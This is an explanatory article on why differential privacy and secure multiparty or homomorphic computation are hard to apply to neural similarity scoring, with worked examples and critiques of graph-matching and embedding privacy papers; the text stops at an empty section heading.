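# Why differential privacy and secure computation are hard to combine with neural similarity scoring

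## Similarity scoring networks and two kinds of privacy protection

A similarity scoring network is a neural network that takes two inputs and returns a similarity score, a number that measures how alike they are. Face recognition systems use these networks to compare a new photograph with a stored one, search engines use them to rank documents against a query, and security analysts use them to look for a known vulnerable function inside a compiled program. Chemists use a closely related kind of network to score how strongly a candidate drug binds to a protein. Often the owner of at least one input doesn't want anyone else to see it.

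Two families of techniques can protect such inputs. Differential privacy (DP) adds random noise so that a result looks much the same whether or not any one person's record was included. Secure computation lets machines work on data that their operators cannot read. Its main forms are secure multiparty computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption (HE). Both families handle sums and averages well but are hard to apply to similarity networks. DP noise that would be negligible in an average over thousands of people can overwhelm a score that concerns only two items. Secure computation keeps the score accurate, but it makes the non-linear steps of a neural network (comparisons, exponentials, divisions) slow and computationally demanding.

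### Embeddings, and two ways to compare them

Most similarity networks turn each input into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. Training pushes the embeddings of similar inputs together and those of dissimilar inputs apart. A common way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the owners scale their embeddings to length 1 beforehand, the denominator is 1 and the score is just a sum of products. This matters a good deal under secure computation, where division is much harder than summing products.

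When the inputs are graphs (molecules, social networks, the control flow of a program), the usual encoder is a graph neural network. *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as two steps, in which a node gathers its neighbours' vectors into one message and then merges that message with its own vector. After a few layers, a node's vector reflects a whole neighbourhood. This creates a privacy problem, because a sensitive feature of one node spreads into the vectors of others.

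Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) built and compared two designs in *Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects*. Their graph embedding model is an encode-then-compare model, which turns each graph into an embedding separately and compares only the two embeddings. Suppose that after the last layer one graph has two nodes with vectors (1, 0) and (2, 4), the other has (4, 1) and (0, 2), and the encoder adds up the node vectors. The embeddings are (3, 4) and (4, 3), both of length 5, and the cosine similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. Because neither embedding depends on the other graph, a company can compute the embeddings of a whole database in advance and index them for fast search. This also helps with privacy, because if both owners have the encoder, each can run it on their own machine and only the final comparison needs protection.

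Their graph matching network is a joint matching model, which mixes parts of both inputs before it produces a score. In every layer, each node $i$ of one graph attends to all nodes $j$ of the other. The network computes a weight for every pair from some similarity $s$ of their vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, and then subtracts from the node its weighted counterpart in the other graph:

$$a_{j\to i}=\frac{\exp(s(h_i,h_j))}{\sum_{j'}\exp(s(h_i,h_{j'}))},\qquad \mu_i=h_i-\sum_j a_{j\to i}\,h_j$$

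The difference $\mu_i$ feeds into the node's next update. For a toy case with one number per node, let the first graph have nodes 1 and 3 and the second have nodes 2 and 2. An encoder that adds up the nodes gets 4 for both graphs, so no difference at all. In the matching model, with $s$ measuring closeness, each node of the first graph is equally close to both nodes of the second. The weights are ½ and ½, the weighted counterpart is 2, and the differences are −1 and +1. For the second graph's nodes the counterpart is the average of 1 and 3, again 2, and the differences are 0. If the update adds only positive differences, the first graph becomes 1 and 4, with a total of 5 against the second graph's 4, and the two graphs have come apart. (A cleverer encoder could have separated this pair too. The toy only shows the mechanism.)

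In experiments by Li and colleagues on synthetic graphs, compiled program functions and 3D meshes, the matching model consistently beat the embedding model, but it requires more computation. The computation for one layer of the embedding model is proportional to the number of nodes plus edges, while for cross-graph attention it is proportional to the product of the two node counts, so two graphs of 100 nodes each require 10,000 pairs per layer. Privacy protection widens this gap. In the matching model, each graph's embedding depends on the other graph, so neither owner can compute one alone, and each layer needs exponentials and divisions on values that mix both owners' secrets.

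### Differential privacy

DP is a property of a randomised computation, which the literature calls a mechanism. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A mechanism $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le \delta+e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] .$$

The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so the two output distributions must be close to each other, and epsilon, the privacy budget, sets how close. Ignoring delta, the probability of any outcome can change by a factor of at most 1.11 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$, and about 22,000 at $\varepsilon=10$. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts typically keep epsilon below 1 for simple statistics but often relax it to 10 in deep learning. Two systems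 described as differentially private can therefore offer very different protection.

Delta is an allowance for failure, and it needs to be very small. A mechanism that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes that person's record unchanged satisfies the definition once delta exceeds $1/n$. The usual advice is therefore to set delta far below $1/n$.

The definition does not specify what counts as one record, and the choice matters greatly for similarity networks. A record could be one edge of a graph, one node, the whole graph, or everything a user has ever uploaded. Protecting a single record at $\varepsilon$ protects a group of $k$ records only at $k\varepsilon$, so a system that protects single edges well may barely protect a node with fifty edges. The guarantee also depends on whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. Replacing a record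 is equivalent to removing one and adding another, and Karmitsa and colleagues count protection under replacement as roughly twice as strong for the same $\varepsilon$.

How much noise a mechanism needs depends on sensitivity, the most that one protected record can change the quantity $f$ to be released:

$$\Delta_p f=\max_{D\sim D'}\|f(D)-f(D')\|_p .$$

The subscript $p$ determines how we measure the change. For $p=1$ we add up the absolute changes of all coordinates, and for $p=2$ we take the straight-line distance. The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise to each coordinate, with density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|x|/b}$ and scale $b=\Delta_1 f/\varepsilon$, and achieves DP with $\delta=0$.

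*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) works through the average age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100. One person can move the average by 0.01 years, so at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the noise scale is 0.02, and with 95% confidence the published figure is within 0.06 years of the truth. The same procedure adds far more noise to a single cosine score. If the protected record is the stored embedding and a neighbouring dataset replaces it with any other, the score can move from −1 to 1, so its sensitivity is 2 and the noise scale at $\varepsilon=0.5$ is 4. About 60% of the time, the noise is larger than the full width of the score's range. Most of the difficulty in applying DP to similarity arises because a score depends directly on one person's record, whereas an average dilutes each person's contribution among many others. A designer can avoid this only by protecting something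 smaller than the whole item, accepting a larger epsilon or weakening the definition.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead. Its classical formula for the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta_2 f\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Gaussian noise is worse than Laplace noise for a single number. It is much better for long vectors, because $\Delta_2$ can be smaller than $\Delta_1$ by a factor of up to the square root of the number of coordinates. If one record can shift each of 400 coordinates by 1, then $\Delta_1$ is 400 and $\Delta_2$ is 20. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, the standard deviation per coordinate is about $566/\varepsilon$ for Laplace noise and $97/\varepsilon$ for Gaussian noise. Embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so papers that add noise to them often use Gaussian noise.

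There is a catch that is easy to miss. The proof behind the classical formula covers only epsilon below 1, and Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that nobody can extend it to all larger values, because the noise that DP really requires shrinks more slowly than $1/\varepsilon$ when epsilon is large. They replaced it with an exact calibration, the analytic Gaussian mechanism. It uses the smallest $\sigma$ for which

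$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)\le\delta ,$$

where $r=\Delta_2 f/\sigma$ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The condition is both necessary and sufficient, and a computer solves it by simple search. It also serves as a check on the old formula. With $\varepsilon=10$ and a target of $\delta=10^{-5}$, the classical $\sigma$ makes the left side about $2.3\times10^{-5}$, more than double the failure allowance that the formula is supposed to guarantee. Below $\varepsilon=1$ the classical formula is safe but wasteful: in the experiments of Balle and Wang, exact calibration removed at least a third of the noise variance.

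Differentially private systems also differ in who adds the noise. In the central model, a trusted curator collects the raw data and adds noise once, to the result. In the local model, each person adds noise before the data leave their device, so nobody has to trust a curator. The standard simple example of the local model is randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. A respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer yes on heads and no on tails. A person whose true answer is yes therefore reports yes with probability 0.75, and a person whose true answer is no reports yes with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx1.1$.

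The local model reduces accuracy. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that every individual has to distort their own data as much as a trusted aggregator would distort everybody's sum, and the variances add up. With 10,000 people, the error of the sum is a hundred times larger. A similarity score involves only two people, so noise doesn't accumulate over a crowd, but the two noise vectors are multiplied together. If both owners add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to unit-length embeddings of $d$ coordinates, the variance of the resulting dot product is $2\sigma^2+d\sigma^4$. For $d=512$ and $\sigma=1$, the error has a standard deviation of nearly 23 on a score that should lie between −1 and 1. Even this $\sigma$ is only about a tenth of what the classical formula requires for unit vectors with $\varepsilon$ just under 1 and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The local model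 requires so much noise because it must make any two possible inputs hard to tell apart, however different they are. Metric DP relaxes this requirement by letting more distant inputs be easier to distinguish.

Two properties of DP decide where in a network the noise should go. The first is composition. Releases about the same data add up: $k$ mechanisms with budgets $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_k$ together satisfy DP with the sum of the epsilons and the sum of the deltas. For many small releases a sharper bound holds, in which a total of

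$$\varepsilon'=\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}\,\varepsilon+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

suffices in exchange for an extra $\delta'$. A service that answers 100 similarity queries about the same record at $\varepsilon=0.1$ each has spent 10 by simple addition, or about 5.9 by the sharper bound with $\delta'=10^{-5}$. Either way the budget runs out.

Post-processing a DP output keeps the same guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't touch the raw data again. A designer can therefore clip a noisy score back into the range from −1 to 1 without weakening the guarantee. More importantly, an owner who adds noise to an embedding once can let others compute any number of scores from the noisy copy without using more of the privacy budget, whereas adding fresh noise to each score uses some of the budget every time. The drawback is that an embedding exposes hundreds of numbers, while a score exposes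 only one.

### Computing on shares and on ciphertexts

MPC lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning only the output. Many protocols rest on secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when combined. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob et al., 2026) uses additive secret sharing with two servers and does all arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a power of two. The system uses $2^{64}$, but 256 is easier to follow.

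To share the secret 7, its owner draws a random number, say 150, gives it to the first server, and gives the second server $7-150=-143$, which is 113 modulo 256. Each share by itself is uniformly random whatever the secret is, so it carries no information. Let a second owner share the number 9 as 77 and 188. To add the secrets, each server adds the shares it holds:

| | First server | Second server | Sum of both, modulo 256 |
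|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 7 | 150 | 113 | 7 |
| Share of 9 | 77 | 188 | 9 |
| Share of 7 + 9 | 227 | 45 | 16 |

The servers exchanged no messages, and they don't need any to multiply by a public constant either. To get $3x+2$ from the shares of $x=7$, each server triples its share and one of them adds 2. The resulting shares, 196 and 83, are a valid sharing of 23. Any linear map with public coefficients combines additions and multiplications by constants, so the servers can also compute the large matrix multiplications inside a neural network this way if the weights are public. To share real numbers, the owner first multiplies them by a constant such as $2^{16}$ and rounds to integers, so 1.5 becomes 98,304.

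Multiplying two secrets is harder. Written out in shares, the product $(x_0+x_1)(y_0+y_1)$ contains the cross terms $x_0y_1$ and $x_1y_0$, and neither server holds both factors of a cross term. The standard remedy is a Beaver triple, which consists of random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c=ab$. A trusted dealer prepares the triple in advance and hands it out in shares. The servers then reveal to each other $d=x-a$ and $e=y-b$. These are harmless, since the random $a$ and $b$ mask the secrets completely, and they allow both servers to compute their shares of

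$$xy=c+d\,b+e\,a+d\,e .$$

Each term on the right is a shared value, a shared value times a public one, or a public value, so the servers can do the rest locally. With $x=7$, $y=9$, $a=12$ and $b=20$, the servers reveal $d=-5$ and $e=-11$, and the sum is $240-100-132+55=63$. Each multiplication uses up one triple and needs one exchange of messages, but independent multiplications can share an exchange. The dot product of two secret 512-coordinate embeddings therefore needs 512 triples but only one round of communication. If one of the embeddings is public, the dot product needs no triples or communication.

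Other non-linear operations require far more computation and communication. A server can't determine even a number's sign from its own share, because the sign depends on the sum of both shares. The common activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, therefore needs an interactive protocol for secure comparison. Security also depends on how the servers' operators behave. Pentyala and colleagues assume that the two operators don't pool their shares and that both are semi-honest, meaning they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they see. Some protocols remain secure even if an operator cheats, but they require more computation and communication.

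HE achieves a similar goal in a different way. A client encrypts its data and sends the ciphertexts to a server, the server computes on them without the key, and the client decrypts the result. Adding encryptions of 7 and 9 produces a ciphertext that decrypts to 16, and multiplying them produces one that decrypts to 63. A single server is enough, and it doesn't need to exchange messages with anyone while it computes.

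HE slows and restricts arithmetic. Common HE schemes hide each message with a small random error, which is unrelated to DP noise. Decryption removes all or nearly all of this error. Additions increase the error slowly, and multiplications by public numbers also increase it relatively slowly. Multiplying two ciphertexts increases it quickly and takes much longer. The resources an encrypted computation needs therefore depend largely on its multiplicative depth, the longest chain of multiplications in it. Because HE offers only additions and multiplications, a designer has to replace functions such as ReLU with polynomials.

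In both MPC and HE, linear layers with public weights add little overhead, multiplying two secret values adds more, and all other operations add much more. An encode-then-compare model that runs its encoders in the clear only needs to protect one dot product, while a joint matching model needs to protect nearly all of its computation.

### Hidden inputs, exact outputs

MPC and HE hide the inputs during the computation but reveal the exact output, up to rounding. DP limits what the output reveals, but it doesn't hide the inputs from whoever computes it. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, explains that if a server holding the raw data is hacked, noise in the published result doesn't protect that data.

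Full cryptographic security does not stop an attacker from inferring facts about individuals from a statistic that the system releases (Fioretto and colleagues). Suppose a service stores the secret embedding (0.6, 0.8) and returns exact cosine scores through a flawless MPC protocol. A user who may submit any vector can query (1, 0) and receive 0.6, then query (0, 1) and receive 0.8. These two scores reveal the whole embedding, and 512 queries would reveal one with 512 coordinates. Attacks are harder but still possible when users can submit only photographs or texts. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) points to hill-climbing attacks on biometric systems, in which an attacker repeatedly adjusts an input to raise the score, and to attacks that infer from a search system's responses whether its database contains a particular passage.

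Combining these tools with similarity scoring can mean using one of them in a similarity network, either by adding DP noise somewhere in the network or by running the network under MPC or HE. It can also mean using both kinds of tool together, with MPC or HE protecting the inputs and DP protecting the output. With one tool, the difficulty is keeping the score useful despite the noise, or finishing the computation in reasonable time. With both, the parties also have to generate the noise inside the protected computation, so that none of them can see it and subtract it.

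Using both lets MPC replace the trusted curator. The parties compute the exact result inside MPC and add noise once, before anyone sees it, so they get the accuracy of the central model without trusting anyone with raw data. NIST calls this promising but warns that secure computation, though improving quickly, is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary execution. The guarantee also changes slightly, because plain DP holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power, while the combination, according to *Multi-Central Differential Privacy*, typically holds only against adversaries who cannot break the cryptography.

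Sometimes combining the two protections is almost unavoidable. NIST describes organisations that hold different attributes of the same people and want to train a model together. They first have to match their records, and adding noise before that step would prevent the match. They therefore have to add the noise afterwards, either through a participant they all trust or under HE or MPC.

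## Laplace noise in a program-similarity network

A service that searches compiled programs for known functions has to learn something about each user's program, and the user may want it to learn as little as possible. *Privacy-Preserved Neural Graph Similarity Learning* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to treat this as a privacy problem specific to similarity networks. Hou, Zhao and colleagues considered and rejected both standard remedies, noise and secure computation. They argued that adding noise to a graph or its embedding is almost certain to hurt a score that has to be precise. Multi-party computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption (HE) suit the problem in principle, since the two graphs have different owners, but they require an extreme amount of computation and support only a few simple operators.

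They therefore designed a network called PPGM (privacy-preserved graph matching) that uses neither, and compared it with a simpler network, with and without Laplace noise. Their measurements only weakly support the objection to noise, and they did not test the objection to MPC and HE.

### What has to leave the device

Hou and colleagues assume that each user's device is trustworthy and that attackers may intercept anything it sends. The graph of a compiled function typically has a node for each block of instructions and an edge for each jump between blocks. A device can run a graph neural network on its own graph without sending anything. Exposure begins when a calculation combines a vector from one graph with a vector from the other, because at least one of them must be sent. Hou and colleagues call the vectors used in these calculations *attackable representations*. These are the least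 that a given network must send, so researchers can use them to compare designs roughly before anyone runs an attack.

Joint matching models do badly on this comparison. The graph matching network of Li and colleagues compares every node of one graph with every node of the other, which exposes all its node vectors to attack. The vectors of connected nodes tend to be related, and *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) describes an attack that uses this. A decoder predicts which nodes share an edge from the dot products of their vectors. The attacker trains the decoder on their own graph, then applies it to the victim's node vectors. An encode-then-compare model, such as the SGNN baseline in the PPGM experiments, sends only one embedding per graph, so the attacker has no node vectors to decode.

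Every design that communicates is also vulnerable to a different attack, called property inference. The attacker collects some graphs, runs them through the deployed network and labels each resulting vector with a property of its graph, such as which compiler produced the program. An ordinary classifier trained on these examples can then guess the same property from an intercepted vector. Hou and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out and aim only to make the guesses less accurate.

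### How PPGM works

Each device first runs a graph neural network on its own graph and keeps the resulting node vectors. It then summarises them several times over, using $m$ *context codes*, which are vectors that the network learned in training and that all devices share. For each code $c_i$, an attention layer measures how well the code matches each node vector and takes a weighted average of the node vectors. For the second graph, with node vectors $H_2$, this gives

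$$g_{2,i}=\mathrm{MHAttn}(c_i,H_2,H_2),\qquad i=1,\dots,m .$$

Suppose a graph has two nodes with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a code is (2, 0). The dot products are 2 and 0, the exponentials turn them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the summary is (0.88, 0.12). A second code, (0, 2), would give (0.12, 0.88). Different codes therefore pick out different kinds of node. (The real layer also applies learned linear maps and does this with four sets of weights at once.)

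The devices now exchange their $m$ summaries. The first device uses each summary it receives as a query over its own node vectors:

$$p_{1,i}=\mathrm{MHAttn}(g_{2,i},H_1,H_1).$$

This step matches the graphs by giving the most weight to nodes of the first graph that resemble the $i$-th summary of the second, so no node vector has to leave either device. The first device then joins $p_{1,i}$ and $g_{2,i}$ end to end for each $i$ and feeds the $m$ joined vectors, in order, to an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence and produces a single vector. The resulting vector, $o_1$, combines information from both graphs. The second device computes $o_2$ in the same way with the roles swapped. Both devices send off these fused vectors, and the cosine between the two vectors is the similarity score.

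Hou and colleagues give a weak argument that fusion hinders property inference. They say an attacker is as likely to intercept a fused vector as an unfused one and can't easily tell which graph a fused vector describes. But with $m=8$, each device sends eight unfused vectors and one fused vector, and an eavesdropper who records the whole session has all nine. The user at the other end receives the unfused vectors by design, so fusion doesn't hide them if that user is semi-honest rather than trustworthy.

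### What the noise did

The experiments used functions compiled from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and OpenSSL. Each project supplied two datasets, one with graphs of 20 to 200 nodes and the other with 50 to 200. For the noisy baseline, Hou and colleagues added zero-mean Laplace noise to SGNN's embeddings before the two sides exchanged them. The attacker trained a three-layer network on a tenth of the training graphs to try to infer compilation properties such as the compiler and its optimisation level.

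All results are AUC percentages. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking. A good system has a high similarity AUC and an attack AUC near 50.

| | FFmpeg, 20–200 nodes | FFmpeg, 50–200 nodes | OpenSSL, 20–200 nodes | OpenSSL, 50–200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, SGNN | 96.29 | 95.98 | 93.79 | 93.21 |
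| Similarity, SGNN with noise | 95.87 | 95.22 | 93.68 | 92.49 |
| Similarity, PPGM | 97.90 | 97.33 | 97.11 | 94.55 |
| Attack, SGNN | 70.70 | 68.66 | 74.82 | 63.74 |
| Attack, SGNN with noise | 69.72 | 67.63 | 75.82 | 65.55 |
| Attack, PPGM | 67.88 | 64.34 | 63.35 | 56.05 |

Noise lowered the similarity AUC in all four columns, by between 0.11 and 0.76 points. It lowered the attack AUC by about one point on both FFmpeg datasets but raised it by 1.0 and 1.8 points on OpenSSL. Hou and colleagues summarise this as generally worse similarity and generally better privacy, but privacy improved only on the two FFmpeg datasets.

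Even those two are doubtful, because none of the four changes in attack AUC is larger than the combined spread of the two figures it compares. Each attack AUC has a ± spread of roughly half a point to two points. The safest reading is that the noise had no measurable effect on the attack. The similarity losses are also uncertain, because Hou and colleagues copied SGNN's similarity scores from earlier publications and trained only the noisy version themselves. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in training.

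PPGM has the lowest attack AUC in every column, 3 to 11 points below SGNN, and scores 1.3 to 3.3 points higher than SGNN on similarity. H²MN, a joint matching model, is the most accurate model in the comparison. It scores 0.6 to 2.3 points above PPGM on similarity, but its attack AUC is 77 to 91.

Fusion seems to contribute little to the improvement. When Hou and colleagues removed the other graph's vectors from the fused features, the attack AUC rose by 2.1 points on the larger FFmpeg graphs and 4.9 on the larger OpenSSL graphs. When they replaced the context codes with a plain average of the node vectors, it rose by 22 and 32 points, respectively. They suggest that attention trained for similarity carries less information about unrelated properties than a plain average does. This finding is useful to anyone who has to release an embedding, but it comes from tests of two properties with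 one fairly small attack network. A better attacker might recover more, and PPGM does not guarantee a limit on how much.

### The missing epsilon

It is impossible to say how much privacy the noisy baseline was supposed to provide. Hou and colleagues call the technique local DP but do not state the noise scale, a bound on the embeddings or epsilon. The README of their code, *PPGM* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), lists the training and attack commands but none of these values.

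A rough calculation shows how much noise a real guarantee would have required. Suppose the embeddings have 100 coordinates and are scaled to length 1. The absolute differences between two embeddings can then add up to 20, so local DP at $\varepsilon=1$ needs Laplace noise of scale 20 on coordinates whose typical size is 0.1. If both sides add this noise, the error in their dot product has a standard deviation of about 8,000, and the similarity AUC would fall to 50. SGNN lost less than a point, so the actual noise must have been much smaller. Even noise of scale 0.1, as large as the coordinates themselves, would correspond to $\varepsilon=200$, which gives no useful protection.

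The experiment therefore can't show that DP fails on this task, since it probably never came near a meaningful level of DP. It does show that a little noise of this kind buys nothing measurable against this attacker. (A contemporary alternative with an explicit local DP mechanism exists in Jin and Chen (2022), *Gromov-Wasserstein Discrepancy with Local Differential Privacy for Distributed Structural Graphs*, which compares graphs through locally computed node vectors.)

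Hou and colleagues argue against MPC and HE without testing either. Their objection is reasonable for joint matching models, and PPGM would also be awkward to run under MPC or HE because it applies attention and LSTM steps to vectors from both sides. But SGNN is an encode-then-compare model, so only its final dot product would need protection. With 100 coordinates, that takes 100 Beaver triples and one round of communication.

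A protected SGNN would have kept its similarity AUC of 93 to 96, up to rounding, which is 1.3 to 3.3 points below PPGM's. An eavesdropper would have seen no embedding to attack, though the score would still have revealed something about the graphs, as it does in PPGM. Unfortunately, this baseline is missing, and it was probably the strongest competitor available.

### Rebuilding a graph from its embedding

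Hou and colleagues also claim that PPGM naturally prevents reconstruction attacks, which recover the graph's edges or node attributes, because no node vectors leave the device. For this reason, they left these attacks out of their experiments. Their argument holds for attacks that need node vectors, but other reconstruction attacks need only an embedding of the whole graph.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already published an attack that rebuilds a graph from its embedding, in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*. Their attacker holds a single embedding of 192 numbers, can query the network that produced it, and has other graphs from a similar source. The attacker uses these graphs to train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each graph to a vector and a decoder network turns the vector back into a table of edges. The nodes of a rebuilt graph come in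 no particular order, so the training procedure matches them to the original nodes before measuring the error. The attacker then queries the victim's network with the same graphs, fine-tunes the decoder on the embeddings that come back, and applies the decoder to the stolen embedding.

On two sets of molecules and one of protein structures, the attacker rebuilt graphs with the right general shape but many wrong edges. The graphs scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, a standard measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match. The match in the distribution of node degrees (the number of edges at each node) ranged from 0.45 to 0.89. The match in local clustering, which measures how often a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, reached 0.99 on the molecules, but this is weak evidence of accurate reconstruction because molecules contain very few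 triangles and almost any sparse guess would match them.

Computing time is the main obstacle to using this attack on programs. The matching step takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of nodes, which restricted Zhang and colleagues to graphs of a few dozen nodes. The FFmpeg graphs average 51 nodes in one dataset and 91 in the other, so the attack is probably feasible on the smaller graphs. PPGM also gives an attacker more data, since at $m=8$ each device sends 800 numbers in its unfused vectors, about four times as many as the attack used. But the context codes discard some information about the graph, and only an experiment could show whether they discard enough to prevent the attack.

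Coarser attacks don't have this size limit. Zhang and colleagues could tell from a single embedding whether a protein graph had more or fewer nodes than a set threshold, with 90% accuracy on a dataset whose graphs average 284 nodes. They could also test whether a graph contained a particular large subgraph, with an AUC of up to 98%. Applied to a program, the subgraph test might reveal whether a function contains a known piece of code. Hou and colleagues cite this work, but only for property inference.

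Later surveys agree that a whole-graph embedding exposes information about the graph's structure. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) lists size, density, subgraphs and approximate topology, but notes that individual edges may be lost. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) describes decoding a single graph embedding into a candidate graph. PPGM's threat model assumes that attackers can intercept whatever leaves the device, so PPGM can't rely on the common objection, raised in *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (2026), that real attackers may not have access to embeddings.

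Zhang and colleagues also tried Laplace noise as a defence, with better results than the noisy SGNN. At a standard deviation of 2, their subgraph attack became much weaker while graph classification accuracy fell only slightly. They chose the noise level by observing how it affected the attack and the accuracy, so this defence has no stated epsilon either. Their task also required less precision, because it involved sorting graphs into two or six classes rather than judging whether two particular graphs match.

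### Noise on the edges themselves

An owner can also add the noise earlier, to the graph itself, and then let anyone run any network on the result. The usual method is randomised response on edges. In *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026), the owner randomises each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes independently. A pair keeps its true state, edge or no edge, with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and flips otherwise. This gives edge-level DP, which makes two graphs that differ in a single edge hard to tell apart.

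The larger FFmpeg graphs have an average of 91 nodes and 137 edges. A graph of that size has 4,095 pairs of nodes, of which 3,958 have no edge. At $\varepsilon=1$ each pair keeps its state with probability 0.731, so about 100 of the 137 true edges survive. But 26.9% of the empty pairs turn into edges, which adds about 1,064 false ones, so fewer than one edge in eleven is real. The average node goes from 3 neighbours to about 26, of which 2 are real. A graph neural network that combines each node with its neighbours will therefore mostly combine it with nodes it wasn't connected to in the original graph.

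The cause is sparsity. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeRefine*, give the expected ratio of true to false edges, which simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{true edges}}{\text{false edges}}=e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\text{edges in the graph}}{\text{empty pairs in the graph}} .$$

For the example this is $2.72\times137/3958\approx0.094$. True and false edges are equal in number only at $\varepsilon\approx3.4$, and reaching 90% true edges requires $\varepsilon\approx5.6$. Larger graphs with the same number of neighbours per node do worse, because the number of empty pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes.

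Similarity scoring compares two graphs, and both are noisy. Suppose a server receives two such graphs along with the correct matching between their nodes. Two noisy copies of the same graph share about 360 edges on average, while noisy versions of two graphs with no edges in common share about 330 by chance. The standard deviation of either count is about 17, so counting shared edges would rank the identical pair above the completely different pair only about 88% of the time. A real similarity network has to work without the matching and distinguish pairs whose similarity differs far less.

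The Laplace noise protects only one edge at a time, but changing a compiler's optimisation level can alter many edges. Edge-level DP at $\varepsilon=1$ therefore provides only a very weak guarantee against the property inference attack in the PPGM experiments.

Several methods try to repair the graph afterwards. Hidano and Murakami (2022), in *Degree-Preserving Randomised Response for Graph Neural Networks under Local Differential Privacy*, observe that randomised response destroys node degrees, which graph neural networks rely on heavily. In their method, each node uses part of its privacy budget for a noisy count of its own edges. After the usual flipping, it deletes edges at random until about that many remain. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a fifth of users making their connections public, classification accuracy or AUC on three collections of social graphs came within about 0.1 of the result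 without privacy.

The method restores the number of edges but does not identify which ones are real. Applied to the 91-node program, with 0.2 of the budget on degrees (the minimum its allocation rule permits for graphs of up to 200 nodes) and 0.8 on edges, it would leave about 137 edges, of which about 10 would be true. The degree estimates would also be inaccurate, because the noise on each has scale 5 and the average degree is 3. Social graphs have hubs with hundreds or thousands of connections, which remain detectable despite such noise, but a block of program code usually connects to only a few others.

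EdgeRefine, from July 2026, tries to find the real edges in the noisy graph. For every pair of nodes, the server computes the fraction of their combined neighbours that they share. Pairs with a high overlap are more likely to have a true edge, so the server ranks pairs by overlap and keeps only the top few, mostly from the edges in the noisy graph. On DBLP, a network of 4,057 nodes, a graph neural network trained on the raw randomised graph classified nodes with about 30% accuracy for $\varepsilon$ below 2.5. Refinement raised this to about 80%. Ding and colleagues also report an average loss of around 5% on the classification of whole molecules.

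These results are less of a solution than they appear, because EdgeRefine keeps so few edges. By default it keeps 1% as many as the original graph had, which for DBLP means 35 edges among 4,057 nodes. Nearly every node is isolated, so the network must be classifying almost entirely from node features. Keeping more edges tended to lower accuracy. On the citation network Cora at $\varepsilon=2$, one model's accuracy fell from 75% to 66% as the number of edges kept rose from 1% to 50% of the original count. For the 91-node program, the default would keep one edge.

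EdgeRefine also gives the server the exact number of original edges. Adding or removing one edge changes that number, so a strict guarantee would need noise on it too. Edge-level DP does not protect node features, which in a program graph might describe the instructions in each block. The owner may want to hide these instructions even more than the jumps between blocks.

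## Gaussian noise on text embeddings

Experiments on text embeddings are more informative than the program-similarity ones, because several include figures for the noise added, how much text an attacker recovered and how well search still worked. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to embeddings of Wikipedia articles at eleven privacy budgets. At $\varepsilon=10$, already a weak guarantee, the noisy embeddings had almost nothing in common with the originals. They concluded that usable search needs an epsilon above 200, but the true figure is considerably higher.

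### Turning an embedding back into text

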